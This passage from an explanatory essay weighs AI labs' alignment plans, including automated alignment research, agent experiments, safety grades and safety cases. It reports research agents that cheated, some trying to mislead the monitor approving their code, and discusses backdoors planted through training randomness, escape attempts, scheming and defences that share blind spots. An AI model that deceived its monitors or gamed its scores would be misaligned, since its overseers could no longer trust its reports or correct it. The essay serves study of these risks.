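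Leike also cites 94 per cent agreement on accepting the most highly rated papers. That is more encouraging, but a lab would need reviewers who can reliably pick out the best work from a very large pile. *Note on something from the superalignment section*, a forum post about a later version of the same argument, makes the related objection that people who are good at spotting terrible papers may not be able to tell an adequate one from a great one.

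Leike accepts that there are exceptions, especially when the author tries to deceive the reviewer. For example, a malicious model could plant a hidden fault in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Reviewers also can't safely run code that might be an attempt to escape. Rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

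His main reply to sceptics is that their argument implies too much. If alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and each company would have to find the solution for itself. This is a good reason to want research that people can check, but it isn't evidence that people can check alignment research.

### An easy result and a hard one

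The answer probably depends on the kind of research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photo contains a bus, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

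Suppose Heron proposes a training method to stop its successor from giving in to mistaken users. Researchers write 100 questions that Heron has never seen, and in each one a user insists on a wrong answer. The successor sticks to the right answer 60 times before the training and 90 times after it. The researchers can see that the method worked on these questions even if they don't understand why. They should also try a different set of questions and check that the successor hasn't got worse at maths, but they know how to do both.

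Now suppose Heron reports that its successor has no hidden goals, and cites ten studies. The researchers can't safely test this by giving the successor a chance to do serious harm, so they have to judge whether its behaviour in artificial tests is evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

The researchers also have to decide how strong the evidence from the ten studies is when taken together. If each study has a one in five chance of being misleading, and these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a one in five chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading could still be one in five. Researchers who treated the studies as independent would then be far too confident, even if Heron had carried out every study perfectly.

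Bowkis and colleagues think this problem will be worse for AI research than for human research. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Models trained to produce convincing work will tend to make mistakes that people don't notice. They may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

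### Can other models help with the checking?

In an OpenAI experiment that encouraged Leike, people found 50 per cent more flaws in a piece of work when a model helped by criticising it. OpenAI also compared the flaws that a model could recognise with the flaws that it mentioned when asked. The difference was surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink in larger models, which worried Leike. For harder tasks, he wanted people to evaluate the work with help from AI assistants, and then use those evaluations to train better assistants.

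One common way to do this is to split a difficult judgement into easier ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought this was a mistake. Commenting on the challenge written up by Rob Bensinger, he answered different parts of OpenAI's plan with three of his own essays, including *Rant on Problem Factorization*, his reply to debate between AIs and similar methods. Another commenter argued that a model could learn to fool the AI critic just as it might a person. The critic would then have to find every serious flaw, because the model would exploit any that the critic missed.

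Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgements, such as how much evidence one experiment provides about a real model. Existing methods also can't combine the answers well when they depend on one another, as those from Heron's ten studies might. Splitting up the problem would still be useful if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

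### Can a model be useful without being dangerous?

Leike thought an AI system that does alignment research could be much more limited than one that acts freely in the world. It wouldn't need to know much biology or politics. It could work without internet access, long-term memory or permission to run arbitrary code, and it wouldn't have to pursue goals over long periods.

Yudkowsky and Soares objected to using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". The title of Wentworth's essay on this part of the plan, *Godzilla Strategies*, suggests releasing one monster to deal with another. The danger, which Leike himself acknowledges, is that alignment research would suit a power-seeking system because it influences how a lab builds its next model. OpenAI also admitted in its plan that the weakest models capable of helping might already be too dangerous unless properly aligned. One commenter complained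 that OpenAI had not explained how it would find out whether they were, and might just keep building stronger models in the hope that the next one would be useful.

The answer depends largely on how good the AI researcher has to be. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sets the standard at or above the level of the best human experts. A system that good would be harder to keep harmless than a moderately helpful assistant. But he thinks alignment research by AI systems could be extremely useful even if it never leads to a solution, because it could produce evidence of how dangerous the systems are.

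Leike answers that the model only has to be aligned enough to do alignment research. He thinks people should still distrust its work and throw out whatever they can't rigorously check. That is sensible, but it makes the plan's safety depend heavily on how well people can check research.

Researchers have already dropped most of the restrictions that Leike described. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave their research agents the open web, an email account and a virtual computer for six days. An Anthropic team, whose experiment is described below, let its agents search the web, keep notes between sessions and write their own training code, though a monitor running on the same model had to approve the code. A run without internet access produced no different results, so Leike may have been right that the agents don't need it.

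### Can labs repeat the process?

Leike says that improving something by trial and error requires a basic version that works and a measure of whether each change helps. The measure can be imperfect, and researchers can replace it when it stops being useful.

Wentworth replied to this general attitude in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, arguing that trial and error works only if people notice their errors and get another chance. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the "aether" to show how science normally recovers from bad judgement. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through this invisible medium, but experiments eventually forced them to give the idea up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on the same process, because a lab that is wrongly confident in a model may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.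 If the lab then uses that model to help assess its successor, the mistake could affect every later generation of models.

Leike partly agrees. He writes that success with today's models does not guarantee success with models smarter than people, and that labs should have to show each new system is sufficiently aligned. But he thinks people who refuse to trust any alignment research done by AI may be giving up a big opportunity.

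Labs could automate the work of making models more powerful well before they automate the work of aligning them. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* notes that companies can ultimately measure AI capabilities by things like revenue, and can usually try again when a project fails. Alignment researchers often have neither a comparable measure nor the chance to try again.

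### An experiment with clear scores

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for Leike's view. Two of the three researchers did the work through Anthropic, which also makes the model they used. The researchers chose ten common alignment failures, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, they picked a small open model that showed it and asked a team of AI agents to train the failure out of the model.

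Five agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, write it up as a short paper, and train the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores and code. They continued for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use questions from the tests.

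The score measured how much the training had closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. In the example above, Heron's successor improved from 60 to 90 out of 100, which closes 30 of the missing 40 points, or 75 per cent. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. With two tests, a method that closed 80 per cent of one gap and 20 per cent of the other would score 40 per cent, while an ordinary average would be 50. If it made no progress on one of the tests, it would score zero.

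The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had not been told about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations, the trained models behaved better than the originals in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

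The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without making the model noticeably worse at something else. A researcher with a second attempt might have fixed that. Researchers at frontier labs might also have done better than the participants.

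More surprisingly, the agents did about as well in the 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in the 30 that Chen and colleagues started from a human idea. But people had already chosen the failures and the tests, and had written most of the research that the agents read. The experiment suggests that agents can search for a good method once people have decided what counts as success.

Chen and colleagues checked the records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. Usually the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the model that approved its code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. However, Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so it might have missed some kinds of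 cheating for the same reasons that the agents tried them.

### An experiment without clear scores

Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model the main questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model has learned to handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude and extra computing power to produce its own paper, which the original authors then reviewed.

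They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got 2 and the other got 1. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found a few results interesting. The agents' first ideas were also similar to the authors' own. The agents did all the engineering, which most of the experts Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected.

Their judgement was much worse. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, then presented the negative results as important findings. Each spent less than half of its budget for Claude.

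The agents' response to criticism is particularly relevant to Leike's argument. They could ask another AI system to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It noticed many of the same problems as the human experts but listed the serious ones next to trivial ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. One outside AI reviewer was more positive about the early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

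This slightly supports the idea that models can help people check research. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems, so they are probably not specific to Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

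The agents in Chen's experiment got a reliable score after each attempt and could make well over a hundred attempts between them. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they did it badly. Leike's claim that research is easier to check than to produce looks right where a good test already exists. The evidence for it is much weaker on open-ended questions, which include most of the difficult questions in alignment.

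### What the labs report about themselves

The labs' own claims don't establish whether AI systems can do the alignment research that the plans rely on. Anthropic's self-reported figure of 26 per cent for research led by Claude covers AI work in general, so outsiders can't tell from it how much alignment research Claude leads or how good that research is. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this claim.

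### Using a weaker model to align a stronger one

Few experiments have tested whether labs can repeat the process with increasingly strong models. In an early attempt by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could choose the training examples but not the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best used only around 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a simulated test of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

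That is an impressive result for so little data, but the unfinished Opus had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was working towards the same kind of test that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the two models were almost equally aligned overall. Sonnet scored 156 and Opus 158 on a widely used index of AI capability, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen with a larger capability gap or after several generations.

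Neither study tested whether a model that can do first-rate alignment research would still be safe to use. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring or choose only the results that suited it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike said that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how current methods will perform on it.

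## What would make a plan credible?

No lab can prove in advance that its plan will align systems smarter than people, but an outsider can ask whether the plan makes sense and whether anyone would notice in time if it was failing. Several people have proposed standards for judging these plans. They disagree about how much secrecy a lab needs and how much help to expect from governments, but their standards overlap a good deal.

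### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

In November 2017 an AI researcher asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would look like. His reply stayed private for more than four years. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, describes several levels for each requirement, starting with "token". These are roughly the levels he considers adequate:

- **Trustworthy command:** everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is.
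- **Research closure:** staff agree to keep discoveries secret, and share them inside the project only with people who need them.
- **Operational security:** a major government could not steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort. (At the token level, random people can't wander through the building.)
- **Commitment to the common good:** the leaders put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of other things that seem to them like good ideas.
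- **Alignment mindset:** the technical lead can invent new safety measures and has enough power to insist on them.
- **Resources:** the project is two years ahead of everyone else.

The demands for secrecy and a long lead come from Yudkowsky's forecast that, for at least a year, the project would have an AGI it couldn't yet use safely, but which a thief could make catastrophically dangerous by removing the safeguards. Someone who doubts that forecast could reasonably accept less secrecy.

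His standard for alignment mindset requires a project to write down its assumptions about alignment as plain statements of fact and keep checking that they are true. This demand is easier to apply to a published plan. For example, the makers of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, might write "Heron cannot tell when we are testing it" and check this every month.

The rest of that standard is much harder for a regulator or a rival lab to use. Yudkowsky admits that he has no clear instructions for improving a project's mindset that don't depend on particular people. He thinks that in practice, improving it would mostly mean trusting him or Nate Soares.

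If a lab that guards its secrets well merges with one that doesn't, Yudkowsky gives the combined project the lower of their two grades, because its secrets are only as safe as the weaker lab makes them. So labs that cooperate closely need to worry about each other's standards as well as their own.

### Standards for a short deadline

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked what a lab should do if it expects to build AGI by 2027 and is willing to follow your plan, but won't accept more than three months of delay.

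Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. By the time an AI system can replace a top researcher, the lab's security must be good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model and the model from copying itself out. The first system that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming (secretly working against its developers).

His plan also depends on evidence about whether models still reason in writing that people can follow and that reflects their real reasons. If they do, the lab should rely mainly on monitoring that reasoning and the models' actions. If not, it should rely mainly on "control", a set of precautions designed to work even if the model is scheming. Either way, the other method is the backup. He thought labs should accept up to twice the cost in ordinary uses, and five times in high-stakes ones, to keep the reasoning readable.

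Hobbhahn called his post low-effort and listed what a better plan would contain. It would estimate the risk, say how much the lab would spend on safety and which risks it would take, and offer strong evidence that its defences don't fail together. Its assumptions would also be consistent. For example, a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also be unwilling to give up much for readable reasoning. One reader objected that the plan assumed governments would stay out, and so omitted work that might persuade them to get involved.

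Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published his own list of goals in *The Checklist* (2024), but warned that it did not commit the company to anything. He wanted a lab to write rough safety cases for its future models, then choose research to fill the gaps in them. He also wanted tests for each level of danger to be ready before models reach the level below it, because a good test takes many attempts to build.

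Bowman also proposed judging safety frameworks by what he called the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of such dangers. A framework passes if another company could adopt it, put a sceptic in charge of it, and still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone could see. The test is demanding because good intentions don't count. Many of the rules already described would struggle to pass, including the one that lets an Anthropic executive approve internal use of a model before its alignment audit is complete.

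Another of Bowman's goals, staying close to the frontier, is more convenient for Anthropic. He calls it perhaps the company's top priority at this stage, subject to its safety rules, arguing that safety research depends on access to the best models. He may be right, but unless those rules are strict, the plan can justify almost any amount of racing.

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on control, described four plans for different levels of political will. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement that gives developers years to work on safety. In Plan B, the US government helps American companies gain time. In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to use its lead to work on safety, and it has months to do so. Plan D is for a company whose leaders don't take misalignment very seriously, so a small group of concerned staff has to do what it can.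 A lab that prepares only for Plan A will be unprepared if there is no such agreement.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They worked from public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey, all collected by 3 June. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. Only five companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

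These grades, from July, were still the institute's latest at the start of December:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| SpaceXAI (graded as xAI) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

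The last column is the closest to a grade for alignment plans. The three leading labs all score lower there than on their frameworks. The reviewers gave the companies some credit for steps such as Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but judged the efforts "entirely inadequate". They also complained that interpretability and reading a model's chain of thought can reveal a problem without preventing it.

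The Independent reported that no company scored above a D for existential risk in the previous edition, from December 2025. The two D+ grades are a slight improvement, but a difference this small could easily come from how the reviewers weighted the indicators.

For the December edition, the Future of Life Institute also looked for a "quantitative safety plan", one that puts numerical limits on the risk that alignment or control will fail. It found none at the eight companies it then covered. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had no explicit strategy for existential risk yet but was working on one. Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" doesn't set a numerical limit, because it could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another.

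The index has limitations. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of the reviewers are active critics of the companies. One of them, David Krueger, called the lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous". Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in and everything the labs published afterwards. The grades are useful as informed opinions about what companies had disclosed by June, but they don't measure how likely each company is to cause a disaster.

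### Seven things to look for

Most of these demands fit into a short list:

1. **Assumptions:** the lab says what it is taking for granted, in a form that someone could check.
2. **A path from method to outcome:** it explains how its methods would lead to aligned systems, including systems more capable than today's.
3. **Signs of failure:** it says in advance what result would show that the plan isn't working.
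4. **A response:** it says what it will do if it sees that result.
5. **Authority:** a particular person or body can stop the work, even if other executives object.
6. **Resources:** the lab sets aside enough staff, computing power and time.
7. **Outside checking:** someone independent can see the evidence and report on it.

A lab could satisfy several of these in two sentences. Heron's makers might write: "If our monitors catch fewer than 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage by 1 March, our head of safety will stop training Heron's successor. An outside assessor will see all the results." Readers could argue about whether 95 is high enough, but they would know what the lab had promised.

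The list omits Yudkowsky's demand for secrecy because it conflicts with outside checking. As a compromise, Hobbhahn proposed that labs publish detailed plans without the secret parts. Embedded evaluators could help with those parts by examining secret evidence without publishing it.

The table applies the list to the three leading labs. The ratings are judgements based on public documents, and the labs may do more in private.

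| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Good, but with no test for which scenario is true | Partial: depends heavily on continuous progress | Good: five, stated clearly |
| Path to outcome | Partial: no current dated goal for alignment | Partial: clearer on containment than on alignment | Partial: detailed, but many methods are open problems |
| Signs of failure | Partial: says what would weaken its case on sabotage | Partial: alerts for incidents, less on whether the whole approach is failing | Partial: alert thresholds for capabilities |
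| Response | Weak: no fallback in the roadmap | Partial: has stopped work, often before it had a rule for doing so | Partial: limits an untrusted model, with no promise to stop |
| Authority | Partial: a named officer, with wide discretion | Partial: leaders can overrule the safety group | Weak: unclear who could stop a deployment |
| Resources | Unclear | Unclear since the 2023 promise of computing power lapsed | Unclear |
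| Outside checking | Partial: METR has seen private evidence, but the public cannot | Partial: broad outside testing, but OpenAI judges many of its own fixes | Weak: no independent audit of its framework |

The entries on authority draw partly on the Future of Life Institute's advice to each company. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

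No lab does well on both the third and fourth rows, which is probably the most serious gap. All three describe ways of noticing trouble, and OpenAI has stopped work before, but none has published a clear rule for when a failure of its alignment methods would lead it to stop. Without such a rule, people will have to decide what counts as failure when they are under the most pressure to continue.

### Why layers of defence need evidence

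All three labs plan to use several imperfect defences at once. Bowman gave a reason on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025. Ideally, researchers would understand alignment well enough to know when their methods had worked, but he thought they were unlikely to get there in time.

As with Heron's ten studies, what matters is whether the layers fail together. Suppose Heron makes 10,000 attempts at sabotage, and each of three defences misses 10 per cent of them. If the failures are independent, the first defence misses 1,000 attempts, the second misses 100 of those, and the third misses 10. Together they miss 0.1 per cent:

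0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that in 5 per cent of cases, one shared cause defeats all three defences. Perhaps Heron has learned to recognise something that all its overseers overlook. That accounts for 500 attempts. Each defence still misses 1,000 overall, so it also misses 500 of the other 9,500, or 1 in 19. If those other failures are independent, the share that gets through all three is:

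0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)³ ≈ 0.0501

About 501 attempts succeed instead of 10. A fourth defence with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the 500 attempts that exploit it would still get through.

A lab that tested its defences one at a time could not tell whether they failed independently or shared a cause of failure, because each would miss 10 per cent of attempts either way. To find out, it would have to test the second defence on only the attempts that the first one missed. The second would catch 90 per cent of these if the two were independent, but only about 47 per cent with the shared cause. A credible plan would include the results of combined tests like this.

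Even a combined test might underestimate the risk. Researchers have to invent the attempts, and may not think of the one that exploits the shared weakness. A model that was really trying to cause harm could also wait for situations in which it expected every defence to fail, so the true share might be well above 5 per cent. Using defences that work in very different ways would help. Cutting off Heron's access to the internet, for example, doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

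### What safety engineers would ask for

A lab would normally present this kind of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term from engineering but not enough of the practice behind it. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers have since used them for aircraft, cars and other systems whose failure can kill people.

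Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of AI safety cases. In established industries, engineers start a safety case early in a system's development and keep revising it until the system is retired. Much of the AI work addresses only whether a finished model is safe to release, and the argument is often just that testers didn't find anything too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where a plane is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

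They also find faults in how researchers build the arguments. In one published example, researchers claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber attack, then present evidence without explaining why it supports the claim. A badly done safety case becomes what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made.

A safety engineer would begin with hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. For each one, the lab should first try to remove it, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It should record this in a hazard log, and a named "risk owner" should be responsible for accepting what remains. Heron's log might contain an entry like this:

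- **Hazard:** Heron can alter the data used to train its successor.
- **Can we remove it?** Not completely, because Heron prepares some of the data.
- **How do we reduce it?** Heron can edit only its own section. People check a random sample, and we keep an untouched copy.
- **What remains?** Heron might make changes too subtle for the people checking to notice.
- **Who accepts this?** The head of training, who must review the entry whenever Heron's access changes.

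Under British safety regulation, the owner of a risk should keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", and can stop adding precautions when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This is harder to apply to AI because, as Feakins and colleagues note, the severity appears to be infinite if a model has even a tiny chance of ending humanity. They think the British principle eases the problem, but it still leaves someone to decide what is reasonable. If that person works for the lab, the company gets most of the profit from a risky decision while everyone shares the danger. Other industries limit this kind of discretion with regulations and common standards, which frontier AI largely lacks.

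OpenAI's training guidelines address part of this criticism, but they stop at deployment. Feakins and colleagues had already objected to separate safety cases for separate stages. They want one safety case that covers a model's whole lifecycle, because a decision made in training can change which risks appear after release.

Some people doubt that this tradition suits AI. Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks safety cases can distort how people reason, and would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI?*, by a physicist who used to work alongside people building missile guidance systems, argues that trying to write engineering-style specifications for AGI now is a waste of time. The physicist blames this on the companies racing to build AGI, not on the people warning about it.

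Feakins and colleagues have shown that many AI safety cases fall short of normal engineering practice, but not that normal practice would be enough for a system that might deliberately deceive its examiners. Their worked example is only a basic illustration. Still, a hazard log and a named risk owner would be easy to adopt, and both would be useful even without a complete safety case.

### Are detailed plans worth having?

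Early plans become outdated, as OpenAI's four-year goal and Anthropic's retired alignment goal both did. Bowman warned that a lab that fixes too many details early may commit to expensive work that turns out not to matter. This is a good reason to make plans conditional and to publish every change, as Anthropic does, but a weaker reason to keep plans vague, because a lab can't learn that its plan was wrong if the plan never ruled anything out.

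Numbers can also mislead. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI because so much about it is uncertain. The calculation about layers shows how a figure like 0.1 per cent can look precise and be wrong by a factor of 50. But stating a number also makes the assumption behind it easier to find and dispute. A lab could publish a wide range, as METR did when it estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and explain what would raise or lower the estimate.

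Perhaps the most important objection is that planning matters more than the written plan. People who have thought carefully about what could go wrong will probably react better to a surprise, even one the plan doesn't mention. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* similarly argues that a lab hoping to use each model to help align the next won't build an organisation capable of this unless doing so is one of its top three priorities.

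Outsiders can't watch the planning, though, so they have to judge it from documents and behaviour. Documents alone aren't enough. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought reassuring public statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match how the companies behaved. The best evidence that a lab means what it writes is that it has followed its own rule when doing so required a sacrifice.

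## How do researchers at different labs exchange views?

Researchers at rival labs argue both in private and on public forums, but usually only the public exchanges leave a record that outsiders can read. One of the best-documented public exchanges about a lab's whole alignment plan began when OpenAI published its plan in August 2022.

### The exchange over OpenAI's plan

In early December 2022, Rob Bensinger posted the challenge from Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned earlier. He asked Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans, leaving sensitive parts vague if necessary. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither lab had a plan, not even a secret one. Soares guessed that individual researchers had pieces of plans but that their organisations hadn't agreed on one. Bensinger had not shown either lab a draft, and he wrote that he hoped Yudkowsky and Soares were "completely wrong".

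Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of writing a critique of OpenAI's plan, but wanted other people to write theirs first. The post also asked readers to do this and to say which of their points they had heard from someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where all three men worked. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to find out whether the field would notice the problems without them.

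Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, replied in the comments. He thanked people for their criticism, asked for more, and linked to a longer defence of the plan that he had posted to his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 5 December. He did not expect it to persuade most of the forum's readers, but thought it would give them more to criticise.

By the end of January, at least four posts reviewing OpenAI's plan had linked to the challenge. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (2022), the result of about a week's work, divided the plan into six steps that all had to succeed. According to the post, OpenAI had adequately covered only the first, building an AI assistant, and had not addressed three of the others, including how to decide when it was safe to build a stronger assistant.

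One commenter was unsure whose plan it was, but doubted that OpenAI's leaders had endorsed it and assumed that it belonged to an alignment team with no power over the rest of the company. Another reader asked what MIRI's own plan was. An employee answered that MIRI didn't currently have one, but argued that a plan mattered most for organisations trying to build AGI.

The other two labs published a little over three months after the challenge. On 7 March 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah posted slides from a talk, *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, which gave the team's views without official endorsement from DeepMind. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) followed on 8 March and gave the views of the whole company. DeepMind's researchers published a much fuller account in April 2025, 28 months after the challenge.

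Neither lab cited the challenge as a reason for publishing. Krakovna and Shah wanted "partial communication rather than no communication", while Anthropic said that more people had become aware of AI progress, so it seemed a good time to explain its strategy. An obvious reason for this new awareness was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022, at almost the same time as the challenge. Both labs had far more people asking what they intended to do.

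The challenge may still have helped. The DeepMind slides include a direct comparison with OpenAI's plan, which is the kind of competition between plans that Bensinger had hoped for. But outsiders can't separate the challenge's effect from that of ChatGPT. OpenAI also kept its main idea, automated alignment research, despite the criticism and built its Superalignment team around it the following July.

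Soares gave part of his own answer in *Deep Deceptiveness* on 21 March 2023. By then, all three labs had published plans that he could check his concern against, which was not yet true in December.

### The main channels

Most exchanges are harder to reconstruct than this one. These are the main ways in which researchers at different labs learn what the others think:

| Channel | Who takes part | What they can say | What record remains |
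|---|---|---|---|
| Forums and lab blogs | Lab staff, nonprofits, and anyone who can follow the jargon | Opinions and results that their employers don't mind making public | Full text, with dates and often replies |
| Invitation-only meetings | Selected researchers, sometimes officials | Early results and private doubts | Some recorded talks or a joint statement |
| Shared offices | Nonprofit staff, visiting researchers, some lab employees | Anything that isn't confidential | Almost none |
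| Joint papers | Researchers at two or more organisations | Whatever every employer agrees to release | A final text and a list of authors |
| Job changes | Individual researchers | General skills and judgement, but not trade secrets | Announcements and CVs |
| Outside groups | Testers who work with several labs | Findings that each lab allows them to share | Reports, sometimes with parts removed |

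### Public forums and lab blogs

Researchers at different labs hold much of their public debate on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Anthropic and OpenAI also have alignment research blogs, where their staff can publish results that are too small or too early for a formal paper. Readers can question what a lab has written more easily on a forum than on a blog.

Anthropic's 2023 essay set out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios without saying how likely each was. When a LessWrong reader asked, an Anthropic employee declined to give an official figure but wrote that staff views averaged out to roughly equal weight on every possibility. The employee called a one in three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying". Anthropic's first goal for that scenario was to recognise it, which the employee expected to be very difficult.

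This gave critics something more specific to argue against. One replied that work suited to the optimistic scenario can be dangerous in the pessimistic one. In this view, Anthropic can safely build stronger models to study them if alignment is easy, but building them is a large part of the risk if alignment is close to impossible. The critic wanted Anthropic to show, before training bigger models, that it could explain how abilities had emerged in existing ones.

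Forums also let researchers disagree in detail. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, members of the team responded one by one to Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting disaster, often agreeing with a claim but not with how he thought it would come about. Krakovna and Shah later summarised where their plan differed from MIRI's view. They agreed with MIRI that a system's abilities might carry over to new situations better than its alignment would, but they didn't think it was impossible for developers to cooperate to slow down.

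Writing informal posts carries risks. Krakovna and Shah later changed their post's title because some readers had mistaken a high-level outline for everything the team had to say about alignment. One Anthropic employee has described asking several colleagues to review even forum comments, and often rewriting them, to avoid saying anything misleading or confidential. A busy researcher could reasonably decide that posting isn't worth the effort.

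The 2022 challenge led to an argument about whether critics should show labs a draft before publishing. It took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk post. A reader asked why MIRI had not shown DeepMind and Anthropic a draft, saying this would have been polite and might have corrected mistakes. Bensinger answered that people should feel free to criticise labs without asking first. Another commenter, who had interviewed many forum writers, said that an expectation of sharing drafts had doubled or tripled the effort of writing about an organisation and had stopped people from publishing important things.

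The original critic was not persuaded. MIRI's staff were paid and well respected, and they could contact the labs much more easily than most readers. Bensinger's general point is good, but the critic seems right about this case. The post made a factual claim about whether two companies had plans, and a short email might have settled it.

### Meetings and shared offices

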